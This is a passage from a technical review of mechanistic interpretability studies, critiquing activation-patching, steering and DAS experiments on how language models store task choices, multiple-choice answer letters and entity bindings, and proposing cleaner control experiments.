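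The split would also show how much of the effect is disruption, since 56.9% is not far above the 50% that guessing would produce. Guessing would flip both kinds of pair equally often, but a slot signal would cause flips mainly in same-task pairs.

### Why replacing the tasks lowers the flip rate

When both tasks are new, the recipient has a preference of its own that has nothing to do with the donor. Even a perfect slot signal can then flip only the recipients that had chosen the other slot. If the donor chooses slot 1 with probability $a$ and the recipient, independently, with probability $b$, a perfect slot signal gives a flip rate of

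$$a(1-b) + (1-a)b.$$

If the donors' choices are evenly divided between the slots, the highest possible flip rate is one half whatever $b$ is, and the observed 31% is 62% of that maximum. If donors and recipients both choose slot 1 four times out of five, even a perfect slot signal gives a flip rate of only 32%, close to the 31% Gilg and colleagues found. So 31% doesn't measure how strong the slot signal is. Subtracting it from 84% doesn't measure a task signal either, because the highest possible rate differs between the two conditions.

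A slot signal also predicts intermediate flip rates when only one task is replaced. This prediction assumes that the model always picks the task with the higher utility, that the tasks are random draws, and that the remaining task stays in its reversed slot. If the donor prefers the translation to the limerick and a new task replaces the limerick, the recipient's own choice is the translation two times in three, because a task that has won one comparison is likely to win another. If the new task replaces the translation instead, the recipient's own choice is the new task two times in three. A perfect slot signal flips the recipient's choice in both of these cases, so it gives a rate of 100% with the original tasks, 67% with either one replaced and 50% with both replaced. The measured rates fall in the same order, so a task signal isn't needed to explain that order.

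The measured drop is steeper than this. A slot signal that worked 84% of the time would still produce 42% with both tasks replaced if the donors' choices were evenly divided, but the measured figure was 31%. A slot signal may transfer less well into a prompt that has little in common with the donor, since the patch also pastes in everything else the token held about the old tasks. The difference isn't clear evidence of a copied task, because in same-task pairs a copied task favours the recipient's own choice and so should make flips rarer when the original tasks are present.

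Disruption could also explain the 31%. If the patch made the choice random in 62% of the recipients, half of those would flip. Sorting the recipients by their unpatched choice distinguishes the two explanations. A slot signal that works 62% of the time would flip 62% of the recipients that had not chosen the donor's slot and none of those that had, while disruption would flip 31% of each group.

The baseline is puzzling too. The same kind of patch flipped 56.9% of all orderings but about 84% of the 200, and the paper doesn't explain the difference or how the 200 were selected. Selection could easily produce the difference. If the researchers kept only same-task pairs, a slot signal that works 84% of the time on those pairs would produce the 84% baseline, and it would produce 57% overall if 68% of all orderings came from such pairs. If they kept orderings that had already flipped in the main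 experiment, a high baseline would be expected, and we could infer little from the sample about pairs in general. How the researchers picked the unrelated tasks also matters, because whether a slot signal can flip the recipient's choice depends on what that choice was.

### A recipient that lists Task B first

Gilg and colleagues use the term "slot", but "first label" would fit their results equally well, because the top option always has the first label in its series, even after the renaming.

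A recipient with its labels out of order would separate the two. Take a same-task pair in which the model prefers the translation, and a donor that lists it first as Task A. The researcher can copy the donor's activation into two recipients:

- "Task B: translate", then "Task A: limerick". The unpatched choice is Task B. A copied position or task also leads to Task B, so only a copied label causes a flip.
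- "Task B: limerick", then "Task A: translate". The unpatched choice is Task A. A copied label or task also leads to Task A, so only a copied position causes a flip.

The test would be cleanest with both tasks replaced, because the donor's task would be absent while position and label pointed to opposite options. The flip rate would be the wrong measure, since it again depends on what the recipient would have chosen anyway. A better measure would be how often the reply names the option in the donor's slot and how often it names the one with the donor's label.

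A test for stored content needs a donor and a recipient that agree on slot and label but differ in the chosen task. Same-slot pairs meet this requirement, but the model may have only a weak preference between their tasks, leaving little to copy. Instructions could also produce suitable donors. In other experiments, Gilg and colleagues shifted the model's choices by putting sentences such as "You hate cheese" before the tasks. A similar instruction in the donor prompt could make the model choose a limerick it would otherwise turn down, listed second as Task B. The recipient prompt would have no such instruction and would list the limerick first and the translation second, so without patching the model would choose the translation, also Task B. Copying the chosen task would then switch the reply to Task A, while copying the slot or label would leave it unchanged.

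### The label the model states and the task it completes

In the patching experiments, Gilg and colleagues scored the model's choice by whether its reply began with "Task A" or "Task B". They report no results for the task the model then completed. A flip rate of 56.9% therefore means the model named the other option in 56.9% of orderings.

The two measures would probably agree most of the time, but that agreement would be weak evidence about the end-of-turn token. Once the model has written "Task B:", every later token can attend to those words, and the prompt shows which task they refer to. Even if the patch transmitted only a letter, the model would probably carry out the task with that letter. Mismatches would be more informative. If a patched model wrote "Task B:" and then produced the translation listed under Task A, that would show that the model had separated the label from the task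 and that some of the preference for the translation had survived the patch.

The required opening may also favour slots and labels over content. Because the reply must start by naming an option, the most useful thing for the model to compute at the end of the message is which name to write. If the prompt asked it to start the chosen task without naming it, the first words of the reply would depend on the task itself, and the end-of-turn token might carry different information. Gilg and colleagues tested only prompts that require the model to name its choice first.

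In the steering experiments, by contrast, a second language model judged from the reply which task the model had chosen, and the paper describes the result as an effect on which task the model completes. The flip rates and the steering results therefore measure slightly different things.

### Steering on the words of the tasks

The patches replace what the model computed from reading the message. Gilg and colleagues also intervened earlier, on the tokens of the tasks themselves, using the direction of their linear probe, which they call the preference vector. The probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 on new tasks and about 0.83 on tasks from a topic left out of training.

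The probe's score also changes when the model's preferences change but the task stays the same. By default, the score was 4.52 points lower on average for harmful requests than for harmless ones. After an instruction to play a cruel character, it was 1.15 points higher for the harmful ones. Scores from a probe fitted to a text encoder's output were lower for harmful requests in both conditions. The reversal appeared in Gemma when the score was taken at the end of a reply that the researchers had written for the model. At the end of the user's message, and at either place in the larger model Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap only narrowed.

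The researchers steered the model by adding the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. They did this at layer 23, with the vector scaled to 6% of the average length of the residual-stream vectors. The probability of choosing a given task was about 0.01 when they subtracted the vector from its tokens and about 0.99 when they added it. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. Steering was similarly effective when one task was harmful and the other harmless. It also worked on the cruel character, which chose harmless tasks when the researchers added the vector to those tasks' tokens.

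These effects are very large, although Gilg and colleagues describe the range of strengths as exploratory. They chose the 6% limit after seeing the results for the 150 test pairs, and 38 of those pairs shared at least one task with the 50 pairs used to select the layer. In the earlier *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, steering shifted the choice by only about 17 percentage points on borderline pairs. The choice of layer may explain much of the difference, because the earlier work used a direction fitted at layer 31, while the later sweep found that steering worked best at layers 17 to 26.

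Steering on task tokens shows that the choice depends on information at each option's tokens. It doesn't show whether the model then stores the task, the slot or the label at the end-of-turn token, since all three would lead to the same reply. The order of the layers fits a two-step process in which the model evaluates the options at their own tokens up to about layer 26 and holds the result at the end-of-turn token from about layer 28.

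It is also uncertain whether the vector represents how much the model values a task. A reader of the earlier write-up suggested that it might only mark what is likely to come up in the answer. Gilg and colleagues respond to a related objection, that the vector merely makes the model follow its instructions more closely, by pointing to the cruel character's harmless choices, which went against its instructions. They accept that this doesn't rule out every explanation based on how prominent a task is in the prompt.

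### What happens when the direction is removed

Steering with the preference vector can control the model's choice, but the model may not need the vector to choose. To test this, Gilg and colleagues removed the vector's component from the residual stream of every token and ran the choices again. Between 98% and 99% of choices stayed the same at every layer they tested, including layer 23, where steering was strongest. Removing a random direction changed more choices than removing the supposed preference direction, leaving between 75% and 96% the same.

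Their simplest explanation is that the model spreads the computation over many directions and doesn't need this one. They also consider whether removing any single direction is too small a change to matter. But removing a random direction changed up to a quarter of the choices, which is evidence against this. It is unclear why a random direction should matter so much more than the preference vector.

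The removal covered every token, including the end-of-turn token, and one of the tested layers was 32, which is inside the range where patches flip the choice. If the model's choice at that point had existed only along the preference vector, removing the vector should have changed many replies. The activation that the patches copy therefore probably carries the choice mainly in other directions. This would be consistent with a stored slot or label, since the probe was trained to predict how much the model likes a single task, with no slots involved.

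### The failure on Qwen-3.5-122B

Steering failed on Qwen-3.5-122B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The probe predicted utilities slightly better in Qwen than in Gemma (correlations of 0.946 and 0.874 at the layers compared), but the largest swing in choice probability across six layers was 0.06, about a fifteenth of Gemma's. At the layer where the probe worked best, Gilg and colleagues tried strengths up to twice the average length of the residual-stream vectors. The swing stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 and did not grow steadily with strength.

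They suggest that steering along a single direction is less effective in mixture-of-experts models, and note that the pilot had only ten pairs. The layers they sampled may be a bigger problem. In Gemma, steering worked best at depths between about 27% and 42% and collapsed beyond about 56%. The six Qwen layers were at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90%, so none was in Gemma's best range and four were past the point where steering collapsed. The stronger steering was at 79%. Depths in two models need not correspond, but the pilot doesn't rule out that Qwen responds at a layer the researchers skipped. They report no end-of-turn patching on Qwen, so the evidence for a stored slot or label in this kind of task choice comes only from Gemma-3-27B.

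## How models turn a chosen option into its letter in multiple-choice questions

In the task-choice experiment on Gemma-3-27B, the top option always had the first label of its series, so copying the slot would have caused the same flips as copying the label. Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test because a researcher can put any letters in front of the answers, such as Q, Z, R and X, and the model still has to reply with one of them.

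Studies suggest that models choose a letter in two steps. The model first identifies the right answer's position in the list, such as third, and later layers then retrieve the letter at that position. Between the two steps, the internal state represents the position, so it would be the same whether the third option were labelled C or R.

Some evidence that models first choose an option and then find its letter comes from models that manage only the first step. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested three sizes of DeepMind's Chinchilla model on MMLU, a broad set of four-option exam questions. They scored each option by the probability of its letter and, separately, of its text. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, got 68% right by letter and 65% by text. The 7-billion-parameter model got 32% by text, somewhat above the 25%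 expected from guessing, but only 26% by letter. On synthetic questions that required no knowledge, only matching an option to a given token, the largest model was again the only one to beat chance.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found the same gap with questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" All their models could write the colour every time, but some failed to give its letter. They also followed Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through its training. Its accuracy on these questions rose from near chance to nearly 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, while it still did poorly on harder benchmarks. So finding an answer and giving its letter are separate skills. Only interventions can show what the model represents between those two steps.

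### A causal model with a place and a letter

Mueller and colleagues write the two-step account as a causal model with three variables. $T$ is the text of the prompt, $X_{\text{Order}}$ is the position of the right answer, from 1 to 4, and $O_{\text{Answer}}$ is the letter the language model should output. The causal model sets $O_{\text{Answer}}$ to the letter at position $X_{\text{Order}}$ in $T$. It takes $X_{\text{Order}}$ for each prompt from a lookup table, so it is a hypothesis only about the second step, not about how the network works out which answer is right.

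Each donor prompt differs from the recipient prompt in that it puts the correct answer in a different position, uses random letters as labels, or both. For example, the recipient prompt might contain a question about the colour of corn with the options "A: yellow, B: grey, C: blue, D: pink". Without a patch, the model answers A.

| Donor's options | Donor's answer | Copying $X_{\text{Order}}$ should give | Copying $O_{\text{Answer}}$ should give |
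|---|---|---|---|
| A: grey, B: blue, C: yellow, D: pink (new place) | C | C | C |
| Q: yellow, Z: grey, R: blue, X: pink (new letters) | Q | A | Q |
| Q: grey, Z: blue, R: yellow, X: pink (both) | R | C | R |

In the last row, the donor's right answer is third, so $X_{\text{Order}}$ is 3. If we copy that value into the recipient, the final step still fetches the third letter from the recipient's own text, which is C, so the model in effect answers that corn is blue. If we copy $O_{\text{Answer}}$ instead, we override the fetching step, and the reply should be R, a letter that doesn't occur in the recipient.

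Only a donor that changes both the place and the letters can separate the two variables. If only the place changes, copying either variable predicts C. If only the letters change, copying the place predicts A, which is also the reply if the patch does nothing.

The last row also tests other hypotheses. If the activation held the content, "yellow", it would lead to A, because yellow comes first in the recipient. The unpatched reply is also A, so the test cannot detect stored content, but a reply of C shows that something other than content determined the answer. The random letters also separate position from the label's alphabetical rank. R is second alphabetically among Q, R, X and Z, so copying its rank would lead to B.

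### Whole-vector patches and fitted subspaces

Mueller and colleagues ran these swaps on Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. They used a set of about 100 questions that they call MCQA and the school science set ARC-Easy, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. At each layer, they tried the swap at the last token of the prompt and at the token of the correct option's letter, and reported the better result.

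The table gives the mean interchange intervention accuracy over all layers in per cent, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets.

| Questions and model | Place, whole vector | Place, DAS | Letter, whole vector | Letter, DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 43 (69) | 79 (96) | 62 (100) | 95 (100) |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 49 (69) | 78 (93) | 74 (100) | 90 (99) |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 42 (95) | 76 (96) | 35 (100) | 86 (97) |
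| ARC-Easy, Gemma-2 | 43 (74) | 76 (88) | 63 (100) | 88 (94) |
| ARC-Easy, Llama-3.1 | 47 (72) | 74 (84) | 68 (100) | 88 (99) |

The perfect scores for transferring the letter by copying the whole vector are weak evidence for the two-step account. At the last layer, the last token's vector fully determines the next token, so copying it reproduces the donor's letter however the model arrived at that letter.

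The scores for place are more informative, but their baseline is well above zero. If the three kinds of donor count equally in the average, a patch with no effect scores 33%, because it gives the predicted reply whenever only the letters differ. A patch that transmits the finished letter also scores 33%, because it gives the predicted reply whenever only the place differs. The whole-vector averages of 42% to 49% are therefore not far above what patches could score without carrying a place.

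A third possibility is that the activation stores the letter to look for. Patching it would then succeed when the donor and recipient share their letters. With random letters, later layers would usually find no match. If the model then gave the answer it would have given without the patch, the patch would also count as successful when only the letters differ. The overall success rate would be 67%, close to the best whole-vector scores for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. For these two models, the evidence for a stored position comes mainly from DAS, which reached between 84% and 96% at its best layer. But for Qwen-2.5, copying the whole vector at the best layer already gave 95%.

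Whole-vector patching can fail to reveal that a model stores the chosen option's position. If one vector holds both the position and the letter, patching copies both, and the copied letter may determine the answer. Mueller and colleagues attribute the low averages to this, and report that DAS separated position from letter in many layers.

The high DAS averages for the letter, 86% to 95% over all layers, are probably due to the choice of token, rather than to the models choosing a letter almost from the start. In the lowest layers, the vector at the correct option's letter holds little more than the letter itself. Pasting the donor's R over the recipient's A therefore amounts to renaming the option, and a model that then answers correctly will reply R. In the highest layers, the last token holds the letter the model is about to write. The two-step account predicts high scores in both the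 lowest and highest layers, with the stored place at the last token somewhere between them.

### Whether a fitted subspace could create the separation

DAS searches for the subspace that best reproduces the causal model's predictions, so it may find one that the network doesn't ordinarily use. For example, a vector might have two coordinates. The first is −1 if the right answer comes first and 1 if it comes third, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in every ordinary prompt, but raising it to 1 would make the model reply with the third option's letter. The recipient's vector is (−1, 0) and the donor's is (1, 0). Copying the whole vector doesn't change the reply, since the two vectors differ only in the first coordinate.

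DAS is free to choose the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The recipient's component along it is $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and the donor's is $1/\sqrt{2}$, so replacing one with the other gives

$$(-1,\,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,\,1) = (0,\,1).$$

After the swap, the model replies with the third option's letter, as the causal model predicts. But the swap worked by setting the second coordinate to 1, a value it has in neither prompt. Testing the direction on new questions wouldn't reveal this, because the direction would work on them too.

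Whole-vector patching would expose an artefact of DAS, as the example shows, because it doesn't fit a direction. The 95% for Qwen-2.5 therefore can't be such an artefact. The check is less useful for the other two models, since patching the whole vector may carry over the letter along with the position.

Mueller and colleagues also tested methods with less freedom than DAS. One first uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most, without reference to the causal model, and then learns only which of these directions to swap. It could not produce the false success in the toy case, because the second coordinate never varies and so would not be mixed into a component with the first. On ARC-Easy, this method reached 81% for place in Gemma-2 and 83% in Llama-3.1 at the best layer, against 88% and 84% for DAS, so most of the separation on those questions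 can be found without a freely fitted rotation. On the smaller MCQA set, it reached 100% in Qwen-2.5 but only 74% in Gemma-2 and 76% in Llama-3.1, against 96% and 93% for DAS. About 100 examples may be too few to select the right components, or part of the DAS score may come from its extra freedom.

DAS evidently can't make every plausible causal model succeed, which is also reassuring. For the carry variable in two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues report that it reached only 37% in Gemma-2, which they describe as chance, and 66% in Llama-3.1. But addition differs from multiple choice in its outputs and in how many tokens matter, so these results don't show how much DAS could inflate a score for place. A closer control would keep the same prompts and use DAS to look for something the model has no reason to compute, such as the letter one place below the donor's answer. If DAS scored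 nearly as well on that, the 96% would be weak evidence that the model computes place.

### At which layers the place and the letter appear

Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only whole vectors, so their results don't depend on a fitted subspace. They copied the last token's vector, one layer at a time, between two versions of a question, both of which the model answered correctly. Most of their detailed results come from the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers.

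When both versions of the question used ordinary letters but had the right answer in different places, the patch began to switch the model's reply decisively at layer 24. Earlier layers had little effect, though layers 22 and 23 had a small one on HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion questions. When the donor version used random letters instead, the patch made the model reply with the donor's letter only from layer 29 onward.

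A third comparison changed the symbols but kept the right answer in the same place, by copying from a prompt with A, B, C and D into one with 1, 2, 3 and 4. Layer 29 was again the important one. In a footnote, Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 encodes the place and layer 29 the symbol there. That would put the two steps at about 75% and 91% of the model's depth.

Another possible explanation is that Olmo needs more layers to settle on unfamiliar letters. The numbered prompts count against this, because 1 to 4 are common labels and the result was still layer 29. But the experiments never changed place and symbols together. A decisive test would change both, by copying a donor like the last one in the corn example at layer 24. If that layer holds only a place, Olmo should reply C, the recipient's letter at the donor's place, and should reply R only when the patch is moved up to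 layer 29.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also used *vocabulary projection*, which converts an intermediate vector into scores for possible next tokens as if it came from the last layer. This shows which token scores highest at each layer. When the options were labelled with random letters, Olmo first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, although none was in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the prompt's letters at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B made the same switch at layer 23 of 28. When the labels were numbers, Olmo gave A to D almost no probability at any layer.

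The early letters suggest that the model may represent a position partly by its usual label, so that "third" is close to "C" until a later layer replaces it with "R". Confirming this would require checking that the early letter matches the correct answer's position, because a general tendency to answer multiple-choice questions with A to D would also raise the probability of all four letters.

The evidence on which components are involved is consistent with the model fetching the chosen option's letter from the list. When the right answer changed position, a single attention head accounted for the effect at layer 24. Only attention can bring a letter from the option list to the last token, and at layers 26, 27 and 29 it raised the chosen letter above the others. The rest of each layer raised all four letters about equally.

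These results cover only questions that the model answered correctly, because Wiegreffe et al. and Mueller et al. excluded the rest. A preference for a particular letter might enter at either step, or after both, and would appear mostly in the excluded questions.

### The heads that select the letter in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues gave the first detailed account of how a model fetches the letter of its chosen option. They studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads each. They found that 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, produced 80% of the total direct effect in favour of the correct letter. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question's answer.

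Lieberum and colleagues call the most interesting of these heads *correct letter heads*. These heads attend from the last token of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise the probability that the model replies with that letter. The letter's vector cannot contain anything about the text that follows it, so the information about which answer is right must come from elsewhere. They traced much of it to another set of heads, which attend from the last token to the text of the right answer. The most important of these is in layer 24, well below the strongest correct letter head, which is in layer 40. They caution that they did not verify every connection in this circuit.

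A correct letter head singles out one of the four letters by comparing queries with keys. An attention head computes a *query* from the token it is processing and a *key* from each token it can attend to, and it attends most where the query and key point in similar directions. Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions were enough to represent the differences among the queries and keys. When they replaced the full queries and keys with three-dimensional versions, the heads worked as well as before. The keys formed four tight clusters, one for each letter, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. When the right answer was C, the query pointed towards the C cluster.

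With the labels A to D, a cluster could stand for "the third item" or for "the letter C". To tell which, the researchers changed the labels and tested the same three dimensions again. With random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which measures how little probability the model gives the correct label. With numbers, the heads seemed not to contribute, and the model itself did badly. Changing the separators between the options or removing the opening sentence made no significant difference.

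They conclude that the heads use both a fairly general feature for an item's place in the list and something specific to the familiar letters. When random letters replaced the usual labels, queries and keys mostly pointed in the same directions as before but were shorter, so the head attended less strongly to the right item. This supports a mixture, because the change should have left a pure place signal intact and eliminated a pure letter signal. They add that the model may instead have seen few lists labelled in a random order, which would make the same place feature weaker on those lists.

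"Place" here means position in the list of options. The prompts differed in length, so the third option could start almost anywhere, and a signal that recorded the letter's token position wouldn't have transferred between prompts.

The failure with numbers shows that a mechanism found with the labels A to D may not be the one that handles other labels. It is hard to conclude more, because Chinchilla couldn't do the numbered task well. Olmo's results show that later models can.

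### Ordered and shuffled labels in reports about an internal change

Similar heads appear in a task whose answer can't be found in the text. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of ten labelled words. In some runs, they kept the prompt the same but added a vector for an unrelated concept to the model's internal state at one of the words. The model had to reply with the label of the altered item, or with "none" if nothing had changed. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B with digits, letters and number words as labels, each in the usual order and in a shuffled one.

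When the labels are shuffled, an item's position no longer determines its label. The third item might have the label 7, so a model that located the change there but wrote the usual third label would be wrong. Averaged over the three kinds of label, accuracy fell from 59% to 50% in Qwen, from 58% to 31% in LLaMA and from 79% to 53% in Gemma. The accuracies with shuffled labels are still well above the 10% expected from guessing among the ten items, so the models didn't rely only on a fixed link between positions and labels. But accuracy fell for every model and every kind of label, which suggests that the usual order helps.

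LLaMA's scores need caution because it reports a change nearly all the time. With shuffled digits, it named an item as changed in about 87% of runs in which the researchers had changed nothing. Its accuracy in the altered runs was 36%, which is still better than chance.

Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that determine which item the model names. In each model, one or two heads in a single layer had the most effect, and the researchers call these *router heads*. Other heads in earlier layers, called *gate heads*, affect whether the model reports any change. In one experiment, the researchers copied two sets of outputs into an unaltered run. The gate-head outputs came from a run with the change at one item, and the router-head outputs came from a run with the change at another. The model named the item from the router-head run in 38% to 40% of runs and the item from the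 gate-head run in 3% to 5%.

So the router heads carry information that selects an item, but even with shuffled labels, it is still unclear whether that information is the item's position or its label. Zou and colleagues patched only between runs of the same prompt, so the third item had the same label in the donor and the recipient. If that label was 7, copying "third" and copying "7" would lead to the same reply. The heads read mainly from the token just after the altered word. The label comes before that word, so the token could hold either the position or the label.

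The averages also don't show how well the heads work when the labels are out of order. Zou and colleagues selected the router heads using only ordered digits, then applied them in all six settings and reported the mean. A mean of 38% could come from a similar effect in every setting, or from 76% with ordered labels and none with shuffled ones. Separate figures for ordered and shuffled labels would show which. Testing whether the heads carry a place or a label would require a donor and recipient with different label orders, for example with 7 on the donor's third item and 2 on the recipient's. The reply should then be 2 if the heads carry the place and 7 if they carry the label.

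## Finding an item by its position, by its name or by a direct pointer

After reading "Ann loves pie, Tim loves jam", a language model can answer "What does Tim love?" To reply "jam" and not "pie", it has to match each food to the right person. It can't have learned these pairs in training, because they exist only in the prompt, so its activations must record them. Researchers call this the binding problem.

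The task resembles a labelled choice, with "Tim" as the label and "jam" as the content, except that the question includes the label to look up. Researchers therefore know what the model should retrieve, and they can make the list as long as they like. The multiple-choice experiments suggested that models store the right answer's position and fetch its letter later, but those experiments had only four options. In lists of 20 items, position is one of three signals that models use, and often not the decisive one.

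### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same tag, which they call a *binding ID*. If a prompt places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, Alice and France would share one tag, and Bob and Thailand another. To say where Bob lives, the model looks for the country that has Bob's tag. If $f(a)$ is the vector for country $a$ and $b(k)$ is the tag of the $k$-th pair, their hypothesis is that the model simply adds the two:

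$$\Gamma(a,k) = f(a) + b(k).$$

Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA 30B by moving the tags and leaving the countries alone. They subtracted the first country's activations from the second's and averaged the difference over many prompts. The countries themselves cancel out in the average, which leaves $b(1) - b(0)$ if the first pair has number 0. They then added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if the model now places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When they also swapped the people's tags, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors had almost no effect.

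The tag is separate from the word's location in the text. Feng and Steinhardt also changed the model's encoding of token positions so that Alice and Bob gradually traded places, and the answers hardly changed. But the model assigns tags in order of mention, so the second pair's tag in effect marks it as second. Feng and Steinhardt tested this with two pairs, one at each end of the list, and found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

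### Three ways to find the answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested models on lists of up to 20 groups, each a clause such as "Ann loves pie". They consider three things the last token of the prompt might hold just before the model retrieves its answer. Under the *positional* mechanism, it holds the group's number, and later layers fetch the answer from that group. Under the *lexical* mechanism, it holds the name in the question, and later layers find the group with that name. Under the *reflexive* mechanism, it holds a pointer to the answer's own token in the list, and later layers go straight to that token.

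Their main experiment copies the last token's activation between two prompts:

- Donor: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"
- Recipient: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

Without a patch, the model replies "pie" to the donor and "tea" to the recipient.

| What the copied activation holds | Where later layers look in the recipient | Reply |
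|---|---|---|
| Position: "second" | the second group, Joe's | jam |
| Name: "Ann" | the group with Ann | ale |
| Pointer to "pie" | the word "pie", in Pete's group | pie |
| Finished answer: "pie" | nowhere | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | Tim's group | tea |

The groups that the three mechanisms point to vary from pair to pair, so a preference for some part of the list can't be mistaken for one of the mechanisms. With 20 groups, a random guess would match any one mechanism's prediction only 5% of the time.

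A model that has found "pie" could output it without a reflexive pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain the pointer by the fact that tokens can attend only to earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector of "tea" can therefore include information about Tim, but not the reverse. If the question is "What does Tim love?", later layers can search the list for a food whose vector includes information about Tim. The same kind of search fails for "Who loves tea?", because no person's vector in the list includes information about tea. They propose that "tea" in the list stores a pointer back to "Tim", "tea" in the question retrieves that pointer, and the last token uses it to find "Tim".

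The patching results fit this account. The reflexive mechanism contributed more when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism contributed more when it came last. In groups of three, both contributed when the answer was in the middle. Experiments that blocked attention also support the account. For questions whose answer came first in its group, accuracy fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the word in the question from attending to the same word in the list and the token after it in layers 8 to 12. For questions with a later answer, accuracy was still 90% when they stopped the question's word from attending to any item in the list at any layer.

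This matters for labelled choices because the label usually comes first, as in "Task A: translate". A model that has chosen the translation task and needs its label faces the same problem as one that must answer "Who loves tea?" If it solves the problem in the same way, its end-of-turn activation may hold a pointer to the token "A", which would count as following the label in a patching experiment.

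### Whether the pointer is already the answer

Copying a pointer to "pie" leads to the same reply as copying the word itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues separate the two with a donor whose answer is missing from the recipient. In the new donor, Ann loves cod. The patched model should reply "cod" if the activation holds the finished answer, but it can't if the activation holds a pointer, because later layers will find no "cod" in the recipient.

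When the researchers patched Gemma-2-2B at the last layer before retrieval, the model used position instead, naming items near the donor's position in the list rather than "cod". When they patched one layer higher, it replied "cod". The model can therefore name a food that is absent from its prompt, so a general tendency to avoid such answers can't explain the result at the lower layer.

The missing "cod" is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers picked the last layer at which a patch does not copy the finished answer. That choice partly explains why "cod" is absent. The comparison with the original pairs is more informative. At the same layer, the patch often made the model reply with the donor's answer when that answer was in the recipient's list.

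Another test kept the donor's answer in the recipient but blocked the last token from attending to it. The model then stopped giving that answer if the patch was at the lower layer, but still gave it if the patch was one layer higher. With the lower-layer patch, the model therefore still has to read the answer from the recipient's own list. This means the patch does not carry a finished output token.

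### Why position is sharp at the ends of a list and blurred in the middle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran these patches on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. They tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, their genres and their instruments. They also tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on eight more tasks with the same structure.

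The pattern was similar throughout. In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups, position controlled nearly all replies when it pointed to the first or last group, but only about 20% when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other replies followed the name or the pointer. The rest matched none of the three mechanisms but clustered around the donor's position. For example, if the donor's question was about the tenth group, the model might name an item from the ninth or eleventh.

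This is probably because the model represents neighbouring positions in the middle too similarly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained linear probes to read a group's number from the activations. The probes distinguished the first and last groups easily, but confused the middle ones, especially in longer lists. The ends also have an advantage unrelated to representation, because they have neighbours on only one side. If the model confused neighbouring positions equally throughout the list, this advantage would less than double the share of correct replies, which is too little to explain the rise from about 20% to nearly all replies.

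Lists with more groups also have more words, so the researchers padded shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of a 20-group list. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups, but length also had some effect. When the researchers put up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, for about 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal became nearly useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

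These results don't conflict with the evidence that models store an option's place in multiple-choice questions. With four options, two are at the ends of the list and the middle ones have few neighbours to confuse them with. For the same reason, a strong positional signal in a choice between two tasks is weak evidence of how the model would choose among 20.

### A formula that adds the three signals

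To predict the patched model's replies, Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in one causal model. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups to which position, name and pointer lead in the recipient. The score of the item in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

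The first term is a bell curve centred on the donor's position, so it also raises the scores of nearby groups. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group, by an amount that depends on where that group is in the list. The width of the bell curve varies with the position it is centred on:

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma,$$

where $n$ is the number of groups. The researchers fitted the weights and the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to patched runs of Gemma-2-2B on the music task. In the fitted formula, the curve is narrow at the start of the list, widens in the middle and narrows again towards the end.

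They measured agreement with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical probability distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The table's columns show whether the question asked for the first, second or third item of a group.

| Formula | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
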